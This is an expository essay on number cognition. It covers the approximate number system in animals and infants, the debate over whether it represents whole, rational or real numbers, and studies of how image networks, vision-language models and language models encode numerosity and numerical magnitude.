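Recordings from neurons are more informative than behavior here. In 2003, Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller analyzed the tuning curves of number neurons in two monkeys. A tuning curve shows how strongly a cell responds to each number of dots. On an ordinary scale, the curves fell more gently toward larger numbers than toward smaller ones. On a logarithmic scale, or one similarly compressed by a power function, they were closer to symmetrical bell curves. The monkeys' choices in the matching task showed the same pattern.

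Stanislas Dehaene took this as support for a logarithmic number line in the brain. The ear and the eye often do some of the compressing for loudness and brightness. Nothing comparable limits how many separate objects or sounds we can perceive, so he thought the compression of number probably comes from how the cortex is organized.

Lopsided curves are weaker evidence for a logarithmic scale than they seem, because the linear model can predict them too. Suppose a cell fires only when the system's estimate is very close to four. In the linear model, estimates of five dots spread more widely than estimates of three, so they land near four more often. With a w of 0.2, the cell's average response would be 33 percent of its maximum for three dots and 49 percent for five. The logarithmic code with the same noise predicts 36 and 54 percent. The two models differ more, in relative terms, for numbers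 far from four, but the cell hardly responds to those numbers. Nieder and Miller's result counts against a linear scale with symmetrical tuning curves, but it does not establish that the scale is logarithmic.

Number neurons also don't fit the definition of analog format neatly. A cell that prefers four fires most for four dots and less for fewer or more, so its activity doesn't consistently rise or fall with number. The parietal cells whose activity varies steadily from 2 to 32 dots fit much better. Number neurons could still form an analog code as a group if they are ordered by preferred number and the estimate depends on the most active cell's position in that order, as the time on a watch depends on the position of the hand. But the order would have to affect how the rest of the brain uses the cells, and tuning curves alone don't show that it does.

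### From a continuous code to real numbers

In 2000, Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman argued that the ANS represents real numbers. As Clarke and Beck reconstruct the argument, duration is continuous, so the brain must represent it with something continuous. Experiments with rats by Russell Church and Warren Meck suggested that the brain represents number with the same kind of neural magnitude as duration, so the code for number must be continuous too. Gallistel and Gelman concluded that the ANS represents the real numbers, which are continuous, rather than the whole numbers, which come in separate steps. They added that it would mostly represent irrational numbers, since almost all real numbers are irrational. They also held that reasoning with real numbers evolved before language, and that language later picked out the whole numbers.

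This argument fails for two reasons. First, duration may be continuous, but an animal could represent it in very small steps, as a stopwatch does, and nobody has shown that animals represent a duration of exactly √2 seconds. Second, as Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis argued in 2005, even if the code were continuous, that wouldn't show which numbers it represents. The symbol "√2" consists of a few separate marks but stands for an exact irrational number, and digital computers use voltage, which varies continuously, to represent ones and zeros. Maley describes an older kind of electronic computer in which seven volts stand for the number seven, so the same physical property can carry two different codes.

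Clarke's buckets show how a continuous quantity can represent only whole numbers. If each goal adds a 250-milliliter glassful to a team's bucket, 1,500 milliliters means six goals. If someone spills in another 50 milliliters, the scorekeeper doesn't conclude that the team has scored 6.2 goals, because the system's job is to track whole goals. Clarke thinks the ANS probably works in a similar way, with only whole chunks of its neural magnitudes representing anything. The comparison shows only that this is possible. We know the buckets' function because a person set them up, but the function of the ANS is part of the dispute. Some of the best evidence for Clarke's view is the effect of connecting dots, which suggests that the system deals with whole objects.

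Clarke and Beck also object that no behavioral evidence shows the ANS representing √2. This objection is weaker, because it is hard to see what such evidence could be. The fraction 1,414/1,000 differs from √2 by about 0.015 percent. With a w of 0.2, it would take some 20 million trials to show that a subject could distinguish two quantities that close, and other fractions are even closer to √2. Any evidence would have to come from the calculations the system performs. Clarke and Beck suggest looking for square roots or logarithms, but they warn that a subject might use a rational approximation. A subject might also judge a circle's area from its radius by relating a length to an area, without using numbers.

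A logarithmic scale doesn't favor any of the candidates either. On a natural logarithmic scale, the number 8 lies at an irrational position, about 2.08, but that position still stands for 8. Logarithmic scales can represent numbers, as on a slide rule, or a continuous quantity such as sound intensity, as with decibels. They make ratios prominent, but this doesn't favor pure magnitudes, the Greek quantities that stand in ratios but have no successors, because whole numbers stand in ratios too. For the same reasons, the log-scaled hidden states that researchers have found in some language models don't favor any of the candidates.

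A code's format can still matter for a different question, whether an ability deserves to be called numerical. Dos Santos (2023), in *Non-Numerical Methods of Assessing Numerosity and the Existence of the Number Sense*, distinguishes counting from tallying. Someone counting five rubber ducks says number words in a fixed order, and the last word, "five", gives the size of the group. Someone tallying them puts down one bean for each duck, in any order, and only the whole pile gives the size. For dos Santos, as for Núñez, only a precise and symbolic method is numerical, and the most common models of the number sense don't meet this standard.

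The scorekeeper's buckets wouldn't meet that requirement either, but they do track how many goals each team has scored. Dos Santos agrees that a non-numerical method can represent the size of a collection, so the conclusion about the method doesn't settle what the estimates represent.

### Ratios and rational numbers

Clarke and Beck propose that the ANS represents rational numbers, which include fractions such as 3.5 as well as whole numbers. Animals' decisions under uncertainty often depend on proportions. For an animal picking berries without looking, a bush where 10 of 12 are ripe is better than one where 20 of 100 are.

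The best-known evidence from infants is a 2007 study by Koleen McCrink and Karen Wynn. Six-month-olds saw displays of blue pellets and yellow Pac-Man shapes. The total number of items varied across displays, but the ratio between the two kinds stayed the same. Infants who had got used to 4:1 looked longer when the ratio changed to 2:1, so they seemed to have noticed the ratio itself, and the researchers had controlled for area. The infants could not tell 3:1 from 2:1, which differ by a factor of only 1.5, whereas 4:1 and 2:1 differ by a factor of 2. Six-month-olds show the same limit with single groups of dots. Clarke and Beck take this as a sign that one system underlies both abilities.

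Stephanie Denison and Fei Xu (2014) tested whether infants of 10 to 12 months would use ratios to get a lollipop of the color they liked. They first found out whether each infant preferred pink or black lollipops. They then showed the infant two transparent jars and took one lollipop from each, hiding its color. For an infant who liked pink, one jar might have 16 pink and 4 black lollipops and the other 24 pink and 96 black. Infants usually went for the lollipop from the first jar, although the second jar had more pink ones. However, the study didn't control for area, and an infant who avoided the jar with more black lollipops would have made the same choice.

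Emily Szkudlarek and Elizabeth Brannon (2021) addressed both of these problems with older children. They showed six- to eight-year-olds pairs of gumball machines and asked which gave a better chance of getting a certain color. Some machines showed the gumballs as dots, and others gave the number of each color in numerals. The children chose well in both cases, although they had not yet studied fractions at school. Analysis showed that they weren't just choosing the machine with the most gumballs of the right color or the fewest of the wrong one. Area was also an unlikely explanation, since the children chose well with numerals.

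Chuyan Qu, Clarke, Brannon and a colleague then combined the gumball task with the illusion produced by joining dots with thin lines. Subjects had to choose the machine with the better ratio and ignore the lines. A machine looked like a worse bet when the lines joined gumballs of the preferred color, and a better one when they joined gumballs of the other color. If a machine has 12 gumballs of each color and joining the preferred ones makes them look like 10, the ratio seems to drop from 12:12 to 10:12.

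Clarke concludes that the system estimates the number of each kind of gumball and then works out the ratio from these estimates. The illusion makes it unlikely that people were only comparing how much of each color they saw, because a thin line removes none of the color. The illusion gives better evidence than the infant studies do that ratio judgments depend on how a scene divides into items.

Clarke and Beck use the same two-step process to explain why the ANS would represent rational numbers but not irrational ones. A system that computes ratios from whole numbers can't produce √2. But this assumes that the first step's estimates are whole numbers. If they are points on a continuous scale, their ratio could be irrational, and the illusion would look the same. The college students who compared ratios of dots with ratios of circle areas were also judging ratios that need not be rational.

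A more basic objection is that a ratio isn't a rational number. Ball points out that rational numbers can be added, so that ½ + ¾ is 1¼, while it makes no sense to ask what 1:2 plus 3:4 is. Ratios are more like densities, which we can compare but can't generally add when we combine two objects. In the lollipop jars, the ratios of pink to black are 16:4, or 4, and 24:96, or ¼. As rational numbers, these add up to 4¼, but pouring the jars together gives 40 pink and 100 black lollipops, a ratio of 0.4. The infants only had to compare the ratios, not add them. Lyons similarly concludes that the evidence supports natural numbers and ratios among them, but not rational numbers such as 3.5.

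Oliver Marshall objected in 2017 that the ANS can't represent the rational numbers because it isn't sensitive to the fact that there is always another rational number between any two. Clarke and Beck replied that a system can represent some rational numbers without being sensitive to all their essential properties, just as it can represent seven without being able to represent a trillion. They could say the same about addition. However, this reply only shows that the ANS might represent rational numbers. Ball's and Lyons's view explains the same experiments and credits infants only with the comparison they actually make. None of these studies presents a group of three and a half things or requires anyone to treat 7:2 as a point between three and four.

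An experiment on adding chances could support Clarke and Beck's view. Suppose a child likes red and green gumballs equally, and a machine offers a 30 percent chance of each. If the child preferred this machine to one with a 50 percent chance of red and no green, that might mean the child had added two fractions. But the child could get the same answer by adding the red and green gumballs and then forming a single ratio. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to show the two chances separately, with different totals, so that adding the gumballs gave the wrong answer.

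## Networks that estimate how many items are in an image

A neural network that receives an image of dots has almost the same problem as a monkey in a matching task. It has to extract the number of dots from the pixels, where number varies together with area, density and other properties. The dispute about animals therefore applies to these networks with little change. Networks are easier to study than animals, because researchers can choose every training image and record all the units at once.

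### Learning to reproduce dots

*Emergence of a 'visual number sense' in hierarchical generative models* (Stoianov and Zorzi, 2012) describes a network trained on 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects of varying size. Its only task was to encode each image in two layers of units well enough to reproduce it. The images were not labeled with the number of objects.

The researchers then looked for units in the second layer that responded to number but not to total area. For each unit, they fitted an equation that predicted its activity from the logarithms of the two quantities. They called a unit a numerosity detector if number had a large weight in its equation and area had a weight near zero. Other units showed the opposite pattern. The average activity of the numerosity detectors varied steadily with the logarithm of the number, much like that of the monkey parietal cells that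 respond in a graded way.

Next, they trained a simple classifier on the second layer's activity to judge whether an image had more than 8 objects, or more than 16. It was right for 93 percent of new images. Its errors depended on the ratio between the number of objects and the reference number (8 or 16), with a Weber fraction (w) of 0.15, which is typical of human adults. The w was 0.14 when total area stayed constant and 0.17 when density varied.

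The way the network estimates number is a problem for both sides of the dispute about continuous quantities. Most units in the first layer respond to a small spot that differs from its surroundings. The numerosity detectors combine the activity of many such units, and a few units that encode total area inhibit the detectors. The network therefore weighs sensory cues, as the skeptics propose, but the weights largely cancel the effect of area, so the result tracks number. Stoianov and Zorzi stress that no stage picks out individual objects.

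### Units that prefer a number

In those training images, number was one of the main things that varied. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) instead trained a network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as wolf spiders and necklaces. They then showed it 336 images, each containing 1 to 30 items, and recorded the responses of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the sorting stage.

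The images came in three sets. One had dots of about the same size in random positions. Another kept total area and density constant, and the last had items of various shapes inside an outline of constant size. There were seven images for each number in each set. For every unit, the researchers ran a two-way analysis of variance, a statistical test that compares differences between groups of images with the variation inside each group. A unit counted as number-selective if it met two conditions:

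- Its response differed significantly between numbers.
- Its response did not differ significantly between the three sets, and neither did the effect of number on it.

The test picked out 3,601 units, or 9.6 percent. Each responded most to one number and progressively less to numbers further away, and the tuning curves were more symmetrical on a compressed scale, as in monkeys. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small second network to judge, from these units' responses, whether two images had the same number of items. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On trials it got wrong, the units responded to their preferred number 91 percent as strongly, on average, as on trials it got right. Nasr and colleagues point out that number neurons in monkeys show the same effect.

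The second network is in effect a probe. It shows that the units carry enough information for the matching task, but not that the photograph-sorting network uses that information. When a monkey's cells respond weakly, the monkey itself makes errors, whereas the errors here are made by a network that the researchers added afterwards.

Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained networks with random weights contain number-selective units. According to *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an article in their university's magazine, KAIST Breakthroughs, these units could support comparisons of number even when relying on total area or item size would give the wrong answer. The team traced this selectivity to units in earlier layers whose activity only rises or only falls as number increases.

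A unit can "prefer" a number, meaning it responds most to that number, just by adding one input that rises as dots are added and another that falls. Suppose that for 1, 4, 10 and 30 dots, one unit's activity is 0, 6, 8 and 9, and another's is 10, 9, 6 and 0. A later unit that adds them gets 10, 15, 14 and 9, so it prefers four dots. The inputs need only vary with something that grows as dots are added, and random connections will produce some combinations like this by chance. A preference for four is therefore weak evidence that a unit has the function of detecting fours.

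### What happens with more test images

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the number-selective units were a product of small samples. They repeated the analysis of the photograph-sorting network with more images for each combination of number and set. The share of number-selective units fell from 9.6 percent with seven images to about 2 percent with 20 and zero with 80. In an untrained network, they found that 12.8 percent of units were number-selective at the original sample size, and this share also shrank rapidly as the sample grew.

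If a unit really responds to number, a larger sample should make that clearer, but it can also make the unit fail the other condition, which requires that there be no significant difference between the sets. A small sample can meet that condition simply by being too small to reveal a difference. Zhang and Wu don't report which condition the units failed. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1 percent of units, or some 376, would pass the test for number by chance, and the original study found almost ten times as many. Unless the test's statistical assumptions failed badly, most of the 3,601 units did respond to number or to something correlated with it. They probably dropped out because larger samples revealed that area, density or shape affected them too.

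This criticism is the confound argument applied to single units instead of whole animals. A unit that passes a few controls may still be responding to a mixture of cues. The criticism also applies to research on monkeys' neurons, because Nasr and colleagues took both their test and their sample size from that research.

Zhang and Wu's result undermines the claim that the network has units devoted to number alone, but it doesn't show that the network contains no information about number. With enough images, even a tiny effect of area becomes statistically significant and disqualifies a unit that responds mainly to number. A unit can be slightly biased and still represent number, just as people's judgments of duration can be slightly biased and still represent duration. Many biased units can also support good judgments together if their biases cancel.

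Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to identify the number of items in an image, using 9,600 images. It gave the correct number for 95.6 percent of new images. About 60 percent of its units still counted as number-selective when tested with 100 images per combination, so the test can detect such units with a large sample of images when a network has them.

Even these units depended on the displays resembling those used in training. When the researchers made object sizes vary 50 percent more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2 percent, staying high only for 1, 2 and 4 objects. With 100 images per combination, no number-selective units remained. The network had apparently learned to ignore size within the range it was trained on, without learning that size is irrelevant to number.

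### Number and its rivals in one regression

Measuring how much each cue contributes is more informative than asking whether a unit responds only to number. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues asked 40 people and 144 networks to choose which of two images had more dots. Like Stoianov and Zorzi's, the networks first learned to reproduce dot displays. A classifier then learned the comparison task from their internal activity. For each person and network, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted choices from differences in number, dot size and spacing, a method DeWind and colleagues had already used with people.

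The three weights define a direction in a three-dimensional space. Every other feature, such as the total length of the dots' outlines, also has a direction in that space. The smaller the angle between a subject's direction and a feature's, the more the subject's choices resemble those of someone who used only that feature. The directions for number and total outline length, for example, are about 18 degrees apart.

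| Subjects | Angle to number | Angle to total outline length |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after one pass through the images | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Adults relied mostly on number, but only five of the 40 showed no bias from size or spacing. Early in training, the networks' judgments were closer to total outline length than to number. By the end, they were closer to number than the adults' judgments were, and the networks' w had improved from 0.32 to 0.22. Testolin and colleagues note a similar change in human development, where four-year-olds give number less weight than adults do and are somewhat more affected by size and spacing. Xu and Spelke's displays for six-month-olds did not fully control total outline length, so a barely trained network could pass the same test by responding to outline length rather than number.

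The classifier was trained to give correct answers about number, so number would be expected to dominate its choices. The researchers therefore also examined the networks' internal activity before any comparison task. They checked whether images that differed more in some feature also produced more different patterns of activity in the best-performing network. After one pass, the convex hull matched the activity best, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for number. After 200 passes, number and total outline length tied at 0.33, with the convex hull at 0.30. Number was therefore prominent without any task that required it, but not clearly more prominent than the other two features. Testolin and colleagues think this reconciles the two camps. The result fits the view of moderate skeptics, who accept that combining cues can yield a representation of number, better than it fits the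 idea of a system that extracts number directly.

### Adding, removing and shaking

Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network on a task related to number without telling it how many objects were in each image. The network received pairs of images, taken before and after someone put an object into a scene, took one out, or shook the scene so that the objects moved, and had to identify the action. The training scenes contained at most three objects. In the harder version of the task, the objects also varied in size and contrast, so that overall brightness was a poor guide to number.

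The network reduced each image to a point in a space, and the points fell along a line in order of the number of objects. The order continued up to 30 objects, the most that the researchers tested. They estimated the number of objects in an image from its position on the line, using the distance between an empty scene and one object as the unit. The estimates were within 10 to 15 percent of the true number and slightly low for larger groups. The researchers also checked whether brightness, total area or the area of the enclosing outline explained the errors in close comparisons, such as 16 against 18, and found no large bias.

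This result is better evidence for number than the tuning of units in a photograph-sorting network, because the position the network assigns to an image affects the task it was trained on. Shaking rearranges the objects without changing their number, while putting and taking change the number by one. Training therefore favors a code that changes when an object is added or removed, but not when the objects are rearranged.

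In Kondapaneni and Perona's network, images of zero to about six objects formed separate clusters, and the "put" action linked each cluster to the next. This link resembles an operation of adding one, which Carey says the approximate number system (ANS) lacks. Kondapaneni and Perona suggest that such links could support counting. But the network became increasingly bad at identifying the actions beyond three objects, and the clusters merged beyond six or so. For large groups, it could estimate the number of objects but could not reliably detect the addition of one more, much like an infant with an ANS and no number words.

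### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. They have learned number words from text, so they could count the objects in an image, estimate their number, or do some of each. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with public weights on 10,800 images of apples, butterflies, human figures or simpler shapes. The models had to choose the number from 12 options between 1 and 100, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 8 percent. Their accuracy ranged from 15.6 percent for InternVL3-1B to 84.0 percent for Qwen3VL-8B. All seven are small compared with the leading commercial models, so the scores do not measure how well the best current systems perform.

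The four stronger models averaged 77.8 percent when all objects had the same size, 79.1 percent when total area stayed constant, and 77.7 percent when the objects had to fit inside an outline of roughly constant length. The three weaker models improved from 20.2 to 32.2 percent when total area stayed constant, although a model that relied on total area should have done worse. Objects shrink as their number grows in that condition, so the weaker models may have used object size as a cue. Or they may just have found small groups easier when the objects were large.

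The stronger models' errors do not much resemble those of the ANS. The models were right 94.9 percent of the time for 1 to 4 objects, 85.6 percent for 5 to 20, and 52.2 percent for larger groups. Above 4, each answer option was roughly one and a half times the previous one, so Weber's law predicts fairly steady accuracy. An observer with a w of 0.2 who always chose the nearest option would be right about 69 percent of the time for the numbers from 5 to 18 and 72 percent for those from 29 to 100. The models did much better than this observer on the smaller numbers and much worse on the larger ones. Their tendency to underestimate large groups, which people share, explains some of the drop. The rest suggests a process that is nearly exact for modest groups but breaks down for larger ones.

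Probes could read the number from early layers of each model's image encoder, in both weak and strong models. Only the strong models preserved this information through the later layers that produce the answer. Fu and colleagues conclude that the weak models fail mainly in turning what they encode into words. They note that their probes are correlational, so the results don't establish that even the strong models use the signal the probes found.

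*Evaluating Graphical Perception with Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which models had to say how many dots, up to 10, had been added to a group of 10, 100 or 1,000. People find this much harder with the larger groups, as Weber's law predicts. Models that had received extra training on the task had nearly the same average error for each group size: 3.23, 3.17 and 3.12 dots. If every number from 1 to 10 is equally likely, guessing at random gives an average error of 3.3, and always answering "five" gives 2.5. The models probably could not do the task at any size, so their flat errors are weak evidence of a departure from Weber's law.

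### Are these networks models of human number cognition?

In *Developing Artificial Human-Like Arithmetical Intelligence (and Why)*, the philosopher Pantsar (2023) distinguishes simulation, which imitates human behavior, from emulation, which reproduces the processes behind it. In his view, the image networks simulate the human ability to estimate but may or may not emulate it. He calls the evidence far from conclusive but thinks research on numerical cognition should include such networks.

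He is cautious partly because of the amount of training involved. A network in a later study by Testolin and colleagues needed about 1.5 million image presentations to reach a Weber fraction of 0.4, roughly that of a four-year-old. It is hard to say how many comparable scenes a child has seen by that age.

Pantsar's main suggestion is that if networks with no built-in provision for number develop the behavior that psychologists attribute to the ANS, people may not need an innate system specific to number either. Estimation might grow out of a more general capacity, perhaps the one for tracking objects. This reasonably challenges claims about innateness, but it doesn't settle what the estimates represent. A general-purpose system could learn to represent number, just as a child with no innate knowledge of trains can learn to recognize them. Pantsar thinks that exact number concepts come from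 culture, so he prefers to say that infants and animals process "numerosities", his broad term for quantities that include numbers.

He also proposes testing whether networks still learn to estimate when trained on images with no clearly distinguishable objects. If they did, the ability would be very unlikely to require dividing a scene into objects.

### Joining the dots

A more direct test would give networks the displays that make people underestimate the number of dots, in which thin lines join dots into pairs. Suppose a network estimates 20 separate dots at about 20. The experimenter adds ten short lines, first leaving them loose among the dots, then using them to join the dots in pairs, and finally cutting a small gap in each line. If the estimate falls when the lines join the dots and recovers when the gaps appear, the network is responding to how the scene divides into items, since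 the ink, density and overall outline hardly change.

Stoianov and Zorzi's network would be worth testing with joined dots. It matches human acuity, but its detectors use local contrast and total area without separating objects, so joining the dots would probably leave its estimate about the same. If so, human-like acuity and good controls for area and density would not be enough to show that a system tracks items the way people do.

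Networks trained on photographs might do better, because recognizing an object involves separating it from the background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compares trained and untrained versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and suggests that the network's coding of number may develop from this separation.

Related experiments give some reason for doubt. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, count each connected region in an image as one object, so two joined dots count as one. Zhang and Wu report that the networks in that study, unlike people, did not learn to recognize even small numbers in a way that carried over to new displays. Guan and Loew (2021), in *Understanding the Ability of Deep Neural Networks to Count Connected Components*, likewise found that networks can solve particular counting problems but can't count connected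 regions in general. A network that can't count regions could still show a weaker effect of joining, since joining biases people's rough estimates without making them strictly count regions.

How far the estimate drops would therefore matter, as well as whether it drops. A network that strictly counted connected regions would answer "10" for 20 dots joined by lines into ten pairs. A vision-language model told to ignore the lines might correctly answer "20", but that answer would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a system that ignores how the scene divides into items or from one that has identified each dot and counted it.

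## How language models encode the size of a written number

A written numeral such as "47" specifies a number exactly, but a language model has to learn from text that 47 is slightly less than 50 and much less than 470. Researchers have studied how models represent this knowledge internally, and their findings seem to conflict. Some find a compressed number line, some a separate circle for each digit, some a set of regular waves, and some a code that follows the spelling of the numeral.

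### From "47" to a hidden state

A language model first splits its input into tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary. Llama 3 has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "47" is a single token. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it splits "47" into "4" and "7". GPT-J has single tokens only for numbers up to 361.

The model looks up a list of values for each token, called its embedding. Before training, the embeddings of 47 and 48 are random and no more alike than those of 47 and "table", so any numerical order among the embeddings comes from the training text. Each layer then adds to the list, drawing partly on earlier tokens, and the running total is called the hidden state. Mistral splits 47 into the tokens "4" and "7", so the hidden state at "7" doesn't reflect whether the number is 47 or 97 until a layer adds information from the previous token. Levy and Geva (2024),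 in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, left the first few layers out of their averages for this reason.

The hidden states of tokens after the numeral can also encode the number. Some researchers therefore study the embedding, while others study the hidden state at the last digit or at a later symbol, such as an equals sign.

Researchers also look for a number line in several ways. Principal component analysis takes the hidden states for many numbers and finds the direction along which they are most spread out. It doesn't use the numbers' values, so if the numbers fall in order along that direction, size must be a prominent feature of the hidden states. A probe is trained on the values, so it can find a direction that predicts size well even if the hidden states vary little along it. A third method is to measure how far apart the hidden states for each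 pair of numbers are overall.

### A compressed number line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used numbers close to powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Their prompts had the form "12=12, 97=97, 1003=1003, 998=". When the model then repeated the number correctly, they recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign. They then found the first principal component of these states.

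They measured spacing by comparing the steps from one power of ten to the next. On a logarithmic line, these steps are equally long, so the ratio between successive steps is 1. On an evenly spaced line, each step is ten times as long as the one before, so the ratio is 10. They repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which uses the numbers' values and so works like a probe.

| Model | Rank correlation with size (principal component) | Step ratio (principal component) | Step ratio (partial least squares) |
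|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In five of the six models, the numbers fell almost perfectly in order along the first principal component. AlQuabeh and colleagues describe the models with higher ratios as closer to even spacing, but even a ratio of 1.33 is much nearer to 1 than to 10. At that ratio, a number's position grows roughly with its eighth root.

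The last column shows how much the measured spacing depends on the method. Mistral's number line is logarithmic along its first principal component, but the value-trained direction, which came from a different layer, gave an unstable estimate of the ratio, 14.87. A method trained to predict the values will favor directions whose spacing resembles that of the values. So a model may have no single number line with a definite spacing.

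A more serious problem is that the number of digits also rises by one from each group of numbers to the next. A code that tracked only the length of the numeral would therefore produce equal steps and look logarithmic, a confound like the one between number of dots and area. AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to rule this out with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The first component explained 31 to 60 percent of the variation for numbers but only 16 to 24 percent for letters. However, in Pythia and Mistral the letter strings also fell largely in order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, which must mostly reflect length because the strings were random. A sharper test would compare numbers with the same number of digits, such as 100, 300 and 900, which a logarithmic code would space evenly and a length code would put in the same place.

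A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Its prompts contained no numerals but asked for the birth years of famous people, and most of those years have four digits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden state at the question mark varied with the year (rank correlation 0.84). In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the correlation was 0.03. But the larger model's hidden state could reflect the person's historical period rather than the size of the number.

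### What "linear" means

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict the logarithm of each number. The probes are linear in the sense that each one reads a position along a single direction. A successful probe is therefore evidence of a direction with logarithmic spacing, although the paper's title seems to contradict that finding.

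The probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true values, but digit count alone could produce much of that correlation. If the numbers of each length are evenly distributed, length explains about 99 percent of the variation in their logarithms. Zhu and colleagues found that in the first layer of the smaller Llama 2 model, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By the eleventh layer, its predictions followed the actual values closely, so the middle layers do contain information about size beyond length. But in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 percent of the true number, and a more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, did no better.

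Written as digits, the numbers from 1 to 9 are all the same length, and each differs from every other by one digit, so neither length nor spelling makes some pairs more alike than others. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put these numbers into sentences for tasks such as counting, comparison and arithmetic, and ran them through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training. The closer two numbers were, in difference or in ratio, the more similar their hidden states were. The pattern of distances among the nine numbers was also nearly the same from task to task. After the best possible alignment, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 or more when the researchers shuffled the numbers.

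This is good evidence of an order that doesn't come from spelling. The order might come partly from the sequence of number words, since "three" often follows "two" in text. Similarity based on sequence alone would explain the effect of difference more easily than the effect of ratio, but the two effects are hard to separate with only nine numbers.

The number line is much less clear in ordinary text. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) labeled each number in 5,000 samples of web text by its order of magnitude. In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, probes explained 54 to 69 percent of the variation in this label on new examples. But the average hidden states for successive orders of magnitude did not form a line. The first principal component explained only 40 to 62 percent of the variation among them, and it took four or five components to explain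 90 percent. By comparison, one component was enough to explain 90 percent for bracket nesting depth in the middle and later layers.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features, to look for features that steadily rise or fall with order of magnitude. In both Gemma models, none of the 20 features that varied most with order of magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. One reason may be that numbers of different sizes appear in different kinds of sentence. Many four-digit numbers in web text are years, so the average hidden state for thousands may reflect dates as much as size. AlQuabeh and colleagues used repetitive prompts that removed such differences, which makes the number line easier to find but less representative of normal use.

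### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva began with models' arithmetic mistakes. If a model added 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 using rough magnitudes, its wrong answers should fall near the correct sum of 833, such as 831 or 834. They found that answers with one wrong digit, such as 633 or 823, were more likely. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100.

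They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94 percent of the time when the units differed, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. By contrast, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would choose correctly between 121 and 126 about 56 percent of the time and between 121 and 621 almost always.

These results suggested that the model encodes each digit separately. Levy and Geva tested this with circular probes, which place a digit t at the point

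(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

on a circle, so that each digit is 36 degrees further round than the one before and 9 is next to 0. For 47, the tens digit is at 144 degrees on one circle and the units digit is at 252 degrees on another. The researchers trained a probe for each digit on 1,800 numbers and tested the probes on 200 others. On average, they recovered every digit of a number correctly 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. When the researchers wrote the numbers in other bases, accuracy was usually no higher than 20 percent. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1 percent of the time.

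Mistral receives numbers digit by digit, so its digit code is unsurprising. Llama 3 receives 47 as a single token, so it must have learned from text that 47 shares a tens digit with 41 and a ones digit with 97. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also finds this layout, reporting that hidden states form digit clusters arranged in a circle and that the clusters are clearer in deeper layers.

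A linear probe that predicts a number's size only moderately well is weak evidence of a separate number line, because digit circles alone could produce that result. Suppose the hidden states for 0 to 999 contained three digit circles and nothing else about number. A linear probe could still predict size with a correlation of about 0.8, because one side of each circle has mostly high digits and the other mostly low ones.

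### Waves shared across models

If a point goes round a circle once every ten numbers, its height rises and falls in a wave with a period of 10. Embeddings can contain waves of many periods. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. Waves with long periods show roughly where a number falls in the range. Together, these waves can identify a number exactly, as the hour and minute hands of a clock show the time.

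In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The probes were based on even spacing, logarithmic spacing, waves and binary digits. Each model has only one embedding per number, so the researchers tested the probes on numbers left out of training. The wave probe was the most accurate and was nearly perfect for most models. In the smallest Llama 3 model, it failed only on 0, 4, 977 and 999. It identified no numbers when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so its accuracy wasn't just the result of a probe flexible enough to fit anything.

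OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The wave probe did poorly on it and its embeddings showed little sign of waves, yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong. Evidently, a model can do accurate arithmetic without waves in its embeddings.

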